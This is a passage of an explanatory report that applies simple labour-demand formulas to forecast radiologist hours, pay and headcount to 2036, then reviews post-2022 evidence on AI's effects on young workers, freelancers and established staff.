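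Giving some scans entirely to AI may still be better than using it to assist radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 227 radiologists and an AI system more accurate than 78 percent of them. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. The conversion formula treats the two approaches alike, because software that handles the scans that fill half of a radiologist's reading time saves as many hours as software that doubles reading speed.

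### Whether AI can read alone

When Mousa wrote in 2025, most tools looked for a single condition in one type of image, but newer ones cover more. In September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared chest X-ray software that detects several kinds of abnormality. The software derives from a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, and *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as one of the first such products. The FDA has also granted a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to report-drafting software from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

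Some AI-written reports are now almost as good as radiologists' own. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which doctors accepted 70.5 percent of the AI's reports and 73.3 percent of the radiologists'.

Europe has gone furthest in letting software read scans without a radiologist. Since September 2026, the company Vara has been certified to report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist looking at them (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made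 by software alone.

Payment rules have driven the adoption of imaging software before. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer detection, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of mammograms. Yet Mousa describes a large study in which clinics that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancers. In November 2026 the data company MedScout concluded that reimbursement still determines which AI tools spread, and that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to read more scans, not to replace staff (Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026)).

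About 30 percent of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a news site of the City University of New York's journalism school. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a Michigan practice and uses AI, told the site that it adds work because he has to make more decisions each day.

### From faster reading to hours of work

The table applies the task-share and conversion formulas to two cases, one in which radiologists read twice as fast and one in which AI does all the reading. It shows how much the hours of work hospitals need from radiologists would change, before counting any growth in imaging.

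| | Output per radiologist | Hours if orders stay fixed | Hours if φε = 0.5 | Hours if φε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff (36% reading), twice as fast | 1.22 times | −18% | −9% | +4% |
| Hospital staff, reading fully automated | 1.56 times | −36% | −20% | +9% |
| Remote readers (80% reading), twice as fast | 1.67 times | −40% | −23% | +11% |
| Remote readers, reading fully automated | 5 times | −80% | −55% | +38% |

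The last figure is not credible, because orders would have to rise almost sevenfold. The other figures show why the time-use study matters so much, because doubling reading speed reduces the need for remote readers more than full automation reduces the need for hospital staff.

As with digital X-rays, φε here mostly measures how many extra scans doctors order because reports come back sooner. Mousa supports a high value with the example of whole-body CT scans, which only exceptional trauma patients had until the early 2000s, when faster results made them a common choice. But extra scans also need technologists to run the scanners. According to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than its size would suggest. Where technologists are this scarce, quicker reading can't add many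 scans, so 0.5 is a safer central value than 1.2.

### Pay and numbers

The next table splits the φε = 0.5 cases for hospital staff into changes in pay and in the number of radiologists, in log points with percentages in brackets.

| | η | Pay | Number of radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 0.5 | −10 (−9%) | −5 (−5%) |
| Twice as fast | 2 | −4 (−4%) | −8 (−8%) |
| Fully automated | 0.5 | −22 (−20%) | −11 (−11%) |
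| Fully automated | 2 | −9 (−9%) | −18 (−16%) |

The lower η is the better choice for the next ten years. The West German estimate for doctors was 0.3. Radiology training takes about five years after medical school, so nearly everyone who will qualify by 2031 already has a training place.

Pay could fall sooner for radiologists whose employers pay them by the scan. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg warns about combining autonomous AI with pay based on relative value units. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 normal mammograms at two minutes each and 50 harder ones at six minutes each, all for the same fee. If AI reads the normal ones, she loses half her fees but only a quarter of her working time, so her hourly pay falls by a third.

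Extra orders would not fully protect radiologists' pay either. When use of medical services grows, Medicare cuts its payment per unit to hold total spending steady, according to ACR Bulletin. Between 2005 and 2021, radiologists provided 13 percent more imaging per Medicare patient, measured in relative value units, while their payment per patient fell 29.1 percent after inflation.

### Growth in imaging

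Older people use at least twice as much medical imaging per person as everyone else, so an ageing population needs more scans, but the increase is smaller than many articles imply. If the share of Americans over 65 rises from 18 to 21 percent in ten years and they use twice as much imaging as younger people, ageing alone raises total use by 2.5 percent (1.21/1.18). If they use three times as much, ageing adds 4.4 percent.

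Most growth therefore has to come from other sources. Imaging per Medicare patient grew by about 0.8 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, or 8 percent over a decade. Adding 4 percent for population growth brings the total to about 15 percent. Langlotz points to much faster growth in cross-sectional scans, mainly CT and MRI, which nearly doubled in number in the past decade. If these scans make up half of radiologists' work and double again while the rest stays flat, total work grows by 50 percent. The forecast range is therefore 15 to 50 percent, with a central estimate of 30 percent.

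Langlotz's forecast is the closest published comparison. He estimated the effect of 15 kinds of AI tool on each of a radiologist's tasks, using his own judgment where no evidence existed, and projected that AI would cut hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the projected saving came from having AI draft reports and handle some X-rays and mammograms alone. He expects growth in imaging to more than offset the reduction.

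His figures do not quite support that. Offsetting a 33 percent cut requires 49 percent more imaging, or 8 percent growth a year for five years, but even cross-sectional scans grew by only about 7 percent a year. The conclusion could still hold if hospitals adopt the tools more slowly, and Langlotz describes his estimates as the upper end of a range.

### Ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

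American programmes increased their training places in diagnostic radiology from 1,208 in 2025 to 1,239 in 2026 (AuntMinnie, 2026). Mousa gives average pay of $520,000 for 2025, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports $571,000 for the same year, up 9 percent. That implies about $524,000 in 2024, so Mousa's figure probably describes that year. Average pay in the survey behind the $571,000 figure was $427,000 in 2019, so it has risen by 34 percent, but only about 6 percent after inflation. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been advertised for more than 60 days. The number of long-open jobs is the better sign of a shortage, because employers also advertise to replace people who leave.

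In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. That narrower claim was closer to the truth, as the AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows. His mistake was to forecast jobs directly from AI's ability to read scans. Even if AI had taken over all the reading at hospitals like those in Vancouver, and doctors had not ordered more scans, the need for radiologists would have fallen by only 36 percent. If hospitals had followed his advice and taken no new trainees after 2016, there would be some 5,500 fewer radiologists today, or about five graduating classes.

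But the past decade is weak evidence that AI will never reduce the need for radiologists, because the tools have saved so little time. If the 30 percent of radiologists who used AI in 2025 each saved 20 percent of their reading time, as Langlotz assumes for report drafting, and reading takes up 67 percent of the day, the whole profession would have saved about 4 percent of its hours (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.67). Growth of 30 percent a decade would offset that in about a year and a half.

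Recruitment shows an early sign of weakness. The number of applicants has fallen by 15.5 percent since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Hospitals left one diagnostic radiology place unfilled in 2022, 19 in 2025 and 25 in 2026. They also offered about 10 percent more places over those years, so the number of new trainees still grew, from 1,128 to 1,214. Students may have been avoiding the specialty for reasons unrelated to AI.

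### The forecast for 2036

The central case assumes that radiologists spend 67 percent of their time reading, that AI halves this time by 2036, that φε is 0.5 and that demand for imaging grows by 30 percent. AI then saves 33 percent of hours at fixed orders, the same as in Langlotz's model but over ten years instead of five. The need for radiologists' hours changes by a factor of

1.30 × (1 − 0.67 × 0.5)^(1 − 0.5) = 1.06

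so hospitals need about 6 percent more hours than today. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Where the range comes from | Hours needed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φε | 0 to 1.2 | Assumed | −13% to +41% |
| Cut in reading time | 8% to 100% | Chest X-ray drafting study; full automation | +26% to −25% |
| Growth in imaging | 15% to 50% | ACR Bulletin, Langlotz and assumptions about population | −6% to +22% |
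| Share of time spent reading | 36% to 80% | Yee; Langlotz | +18% to +1% |

The forecast is therefore that hospitals will need about as many radiologist hours in 2036 as now, with a range from 25% fewer to 40% more. The range would be wider if several inputs moved in the same direction at once. The response of orders, φε, affects the result most and is also the input with the least evidence. The cut in reading time has almost as large an effect.

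BLS projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). If that growth happens, pay in the central case stays about the same after inflation. If AI takes over all reading by 2036, the hours of radiologists' work needed fall by 25 percent, while the number of radiologists would otherwise have grown. With η at 0.5, pay would then be almost 30 percent lower than today and there would be about 11 percent fewer radiologists.

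Two observations would overturn the central forecast. One is that productivity grows but orders do not respond. In the central case, output per hour rises by about 4 percent a year and orders by nearly 5 percent. If output per hour grew that fast for several years while orders grew by less than 3 percent a year, φε would be close to zero and the need for radiologists would be shrinking by more than 1 percent a year.

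The other is Medicare starting to pay for scans that no physician has read. Hospitals could then hand whole categories of scans to AI, as European breast screening programmes now can. With the other inputs at their central values, the need for radiologists falls below today's level once AI removes more than about 61 percent of reading time. For remote readers the threshold is about 51 percent. For staff who spend only 36 percent of their day reading, even fully automating reading would not reduce the need below today's level, because 30 percent growth in imaging would outweigh the time saved.

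## Checking such forecasts against labour data since 2022

AI has saved radiologists little time so far, but software developers, customer service staff and office clerks have been using language models since late 2022. Researchers can use their employment records to test whether a productivity gain from AI affects a profession the way a fall in demand would.

Past shocks suggest that hiring of newcomers and the hours of self-employed people will fall first, pay will fall later, and employers will dismiss established staff last.

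### Fewer jobs for newcomers

The clearest change is among people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

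The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people in the most exposed occupations, where young workers left or lost jobs less often than before. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the US household survey. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level. The fall is barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college. The rate did not fall for workers over 25.

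AI could plausibly have caused a gap of 19 percent, even though it saves most people little time. The 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the missing jobs are less than 2 percent of the total. In figures that Meng and Chen use, Americans report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. AI could therefore explain the whole gap if employers used nearly all of the saved time to hire fewer people. A smaller share of that time would be enough if exposed occupations save more than average. The small share of young workers also explains why the gap is hard to see in total employment, which grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, against 6 percent in the whole sample.

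Other causes could have produced some of the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. With that control, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was still 18 percentage points, and it kept widening after rates had peaked.

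Controlling for education matters much more. Among occupations with a similar share of graduates, the gap halves from 18 to 9 points. If employers have become less keen to hire recent graduates for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is the better estimate. But language models are particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so the control may also remove part of AI's effect, in which case 18 is closer.

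By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, the first 13 of which reversed the earlier rise.

The size of the gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms (23 and 21 points) but different ones for education, health and public administration. The ADP sample also follows a fixed set of firms, so a job that moves to a firm outside that set counts as lost.

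Two other findings are harder to explain without AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude carry out tasks for them, but not in those where people mostly use it to support their own work. In the states where people use Claude most, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent, more than in the states where they use it least. However, the states with the most use may also have more technology firms, which were cutting back for other reasons.

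### Workplaces with and without chatbots

If AI caused the fall in junior jobs, the fall should be larger at workplaces that use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of jobs, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

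Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, as it did in the United States, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff at those workplaces. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a national decline of about 0.6 points, or roughly a quarter.

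This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, though the test can miss two effects. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. It can also lose orders because its customers use a chatbot instead. The records also end in 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

### Hours and pay of established staff

Danish chatbot users work as many hours as before, and their earnings have not changed relative to those of non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2 percent and find no effect among daily users. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earn about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but that difference existed before ChatGPT. About 85 percent of users spend the time they save on other work tasks, and fewer than 10 percent take more breaks. This fits the expectation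 that employees, unlike owners, rarely get a shorter week when their work gets quicker.

The study found no effect on pay, but it could not have detected cuts as small as those the formulas predict. In an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at 3 percent. If φε is 0.5, a 3 percent productivity gain is equivalent to a fall in demand of about 1.5 percent. The formulas then predict a pay cut of 0.6 percent when the labour supply elasticity, η, is 2, and 1.9 percent when it is 0.3. Comparing users with non-users would also miss the cut, because the two groups compete for the same jobs and pay would fall for everyone in the occupation. As a partial check, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

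In the ADP records, base pay varied little with exposure to AI. For people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, while starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed occupations, so some pay cuts could be missing from these records.

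In these results, employers kept pay steady and hired fewer people, contrary to the formulas' prediction that pay absorbs most of the loss in the first few years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may be slow to adjust. For the first few years, forecasters should therefore hold pay constant and assign the whole loss of work to headcount, mainly to newcomers.

The lowest-paid workers may be an exception. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) combines German job advertisements with administrative records from 2017 to 2023. It measures exposure by the share of advertisements for an occupation in a given area that asked for AI skills. On average, a rise in this share had no effect on earnings or days worked. But when it doubled, the lowest-paid tenth of workers lost 3.9 percent of their earnings and eight days of work a year, while experts gained 0.65 percent, or about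 €400. Storm and colleagues call the result for the lowest-paid suggestive. It resembles the effect of Chinese imports, which hurt low-paid factory workers most. Nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT, though, and an advertisement that asks for AI skills may come from a firm that is building AI rather than using it to replace staff.

Dismissals have not risen in most of these records. In the ADP sample, people left or lost their jobs less often after 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use created and cut jobs at the same rate as others. However, Hyman and colleagues (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

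So far, newcomers have been hurt first, as expected. But hiring slowed across the American economy while layoffs stayed low, and an ordinary slowdown of that kind also hurts newcomers first. We can't tell from the order alone whether AI is the cause.

### Freelancers

Freelancers should lose work sooner than employees, because their contracts are short and clients can stop ordering. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) studies payments by thousands of firms that use Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The share of the firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none three years later.

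Stevens's sample exaggerates this decline because it includes only firms that bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and so leaves out any that started later. Firms often hire a freelancer for a single project, so some would have stopped buying anyway. If 5 percent of the remaining clients stopped each quarter for reasons unrelated to AI, 46 percent would be gone after three years.

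Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each $1 drop in spending on freelance marketplaces came with a 3-cent rise in spending on AI. Stevens infers that AI cuts costs 20- to 25-fold. But the ratio would be the same if most of the drop had nothing to do with AI. These firms had also spent considerably more on freelancers in late 2021, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.

Comparing demand across skills is a better test, because ordinary client turnover should affect all skills. Stevens cites a study of freelance platforms in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. AI takes away both hours and income from translators, much as the stent did from heart surgeons.

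### What a null result can exclude

Many studies have found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. To interpret this result, we need to know how large a fall each study could have detected. Meng and Chen ask whether the data can rule out an extreme case in which every hour workers saved with AI became an hour of lost employment.

Employed Americans spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and each hour of use saved roughly 0.36 hours of work. Exposed occupations use AI more, so in the extreme case they should have lost more jobs than other occupations. Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, using the US household survey. Employment grew about 1 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the rest, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 percent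 less to nearly 8 percent more.

Their figures imply a relative fall of about 4.6 percent in the extreme case, where employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. That is just inside the interval, so the null result is compatible with both the extreme case and no job losses at all. A second comparison, with a wider margin, gives the same answer. In an earlier calculation, one version of the Budget Lab comparison seemed to exclude the extreme case, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen raised the number of simulated samples from 499 to about two million.

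Unemployment is an even weaker test of gradual losses. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with people whose jobs AI hardly touches, and estimates that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point. That would be enough to reveal a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent, as in a white-collar Great Recession. But Meng and Chen give an unemployed person a 45 percent chance each month of finding work or no longer looking, so slow losses hardly build up in the unemployment rate. On their assumptions, even if all the time saved by AI had turned into lost jobs, unemployment in the exposed group would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

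The Danish result is more precise, but it also does not rule out some displacement. Meng and Chen calculate that the largest fall in early-career jobs consistent with it would mean employers had turned about a third of the time saved into lost jobs.

### Exposure measures and placebo periods

All of these comparisons depend on ranking occupations correctly. Anthropic reports that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that people were using Claude for only 33 percent of them. The choice of measure can change a result. Occupations with 10 points more actual use have official growth projections that are 0.6 points lower, while theoretical use has no relationship with the projections. Neither measure shows how many hours AI saves, so Meng and Chen recommend that employment trackers report the hours of AI use in each occupation.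 Lee adds that data on use are often proprietary and inconsistently recorded, so researchers must rely on noisy substitutes.

Some popular measures of AI activity can rise even when that activity hasn't increased. Suppose a country hires 10 AI specialists and 190 other people one year, and 10 specialists and 90 others the next. AI's share of hiring doubles from 5 to 10 percent, although the number of specialists hired is the same. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, raise this problem with a widely quoted OECD index, which compares growth in AI hiring with growth in all hiring. They found that employment grew about 0.5 percentage points more slowly in European countries where the index was one standard deviation higher. But the smallest effect their data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times that size. In newer data, the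 relationship disappeared when they left out 2021, when the employment survey changed.

A placebo test applies the same comparison to a period before the technology existed. If it finds a similar effect, the method is probably picking up something other than the technology. Without controlling for broad occupational group, Meng and Chen found that occupations with one standard deviation more AI use grew 2.7 percent less between 2022 and 2025. The same occupations had grown 1.6 percent less between 2016 and 2019, although the earlier estimate was not statistically significant. The unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers widened by 0.21 points after ChatGPT's release, but it had widened by more, 0.31 points, over a similar placebo period starting in late 2015.

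The ADP comparison is harder to check this way because its longest series starts in 2018, and the pandemic distorted most of the years between then and ChatGPT's release.

### How earlier job forecasts fared

Anthropic's report cites a well-known attempt to measure which American jobs companies could move abroad. That study classed about a quarter of jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of them had seen healthy growth. It measured which jobs companies could move, and many companies had reasons not to move them. AI exposure scores have the same limitation.

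Official projections have done slightly better. Anthropic reports that the government's forecasts of growth by occupation were right about direction but added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line. Forecasters of AI's effects should make the same comparison. Suppose a profession of 1,000 people has been growing by 1 percent a year, so the trend points to 1,105 in ten years. A forecaster who expects AI to cut jobs predicts 900, and the true figure turns out to be 1,000. The forecast missed by 100 and the trend by 105, so accounting for AI made the prediction only slightly more accurate.

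A technology's effects can remain disputed even in hindsight. Anthropic notes that studies of industrial robots have reached opposite conclusions about jobs. Forecasts for AI also differ widely, and Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Payroll data to June 2026 show no economy-wide losses of the kind Amodei described, but his forecast runs until 2030.

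### What to follow in a given profession

National surveys include too few members of most professions to show a change quickly. Licensing registers, training-place statistics, payroll records and insurers' billing data are usually better. The readings in the table need to be compared with similar professions that use AI little, and with the same profession before 2020.

| Indicator | Supports the analogy with a fall in demand | Counts against it |
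|---|---|---|
| Orders and output per hour | Output per hour grows faster than orders | Orders keep up |
| Hiring of newcomers | Falls more than in similar professions that use AI little | Falls equally in both |
| Applicants per training place | Falls after hiring slows | Holds steady for years after hiring slows |
| Billed hours of self-employed members | Fall, most of all for tasks that AI does well | Fall equally for all tasks, or hold steady |
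| Pay of the same people over time | Grows more slowly, some years after hiring falls | Grows faster while hiring also rises |
| Departures of established staff | Rise once the need for labour shrinks faster than people retire | Rise while employers still recruit as many newcomers |

A drop in applicants was an early sign of falling demand in heart surgery, but students also react to news about AI, so applications can fall before the amount of work does. If hiring hasn't fallen too, a drop in applications is evidence of what students expect.

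Orders and output per hour are the most direct evidence. If output per hour grows no more than about 3 percentage points a year faster than orders, retirements can account for the fall in the number of workers needed. If employers dismiss many established staff even within that limit, the forecaster should look for another cause, such as a recession or firms cutting jobs because they expect more from AI later.
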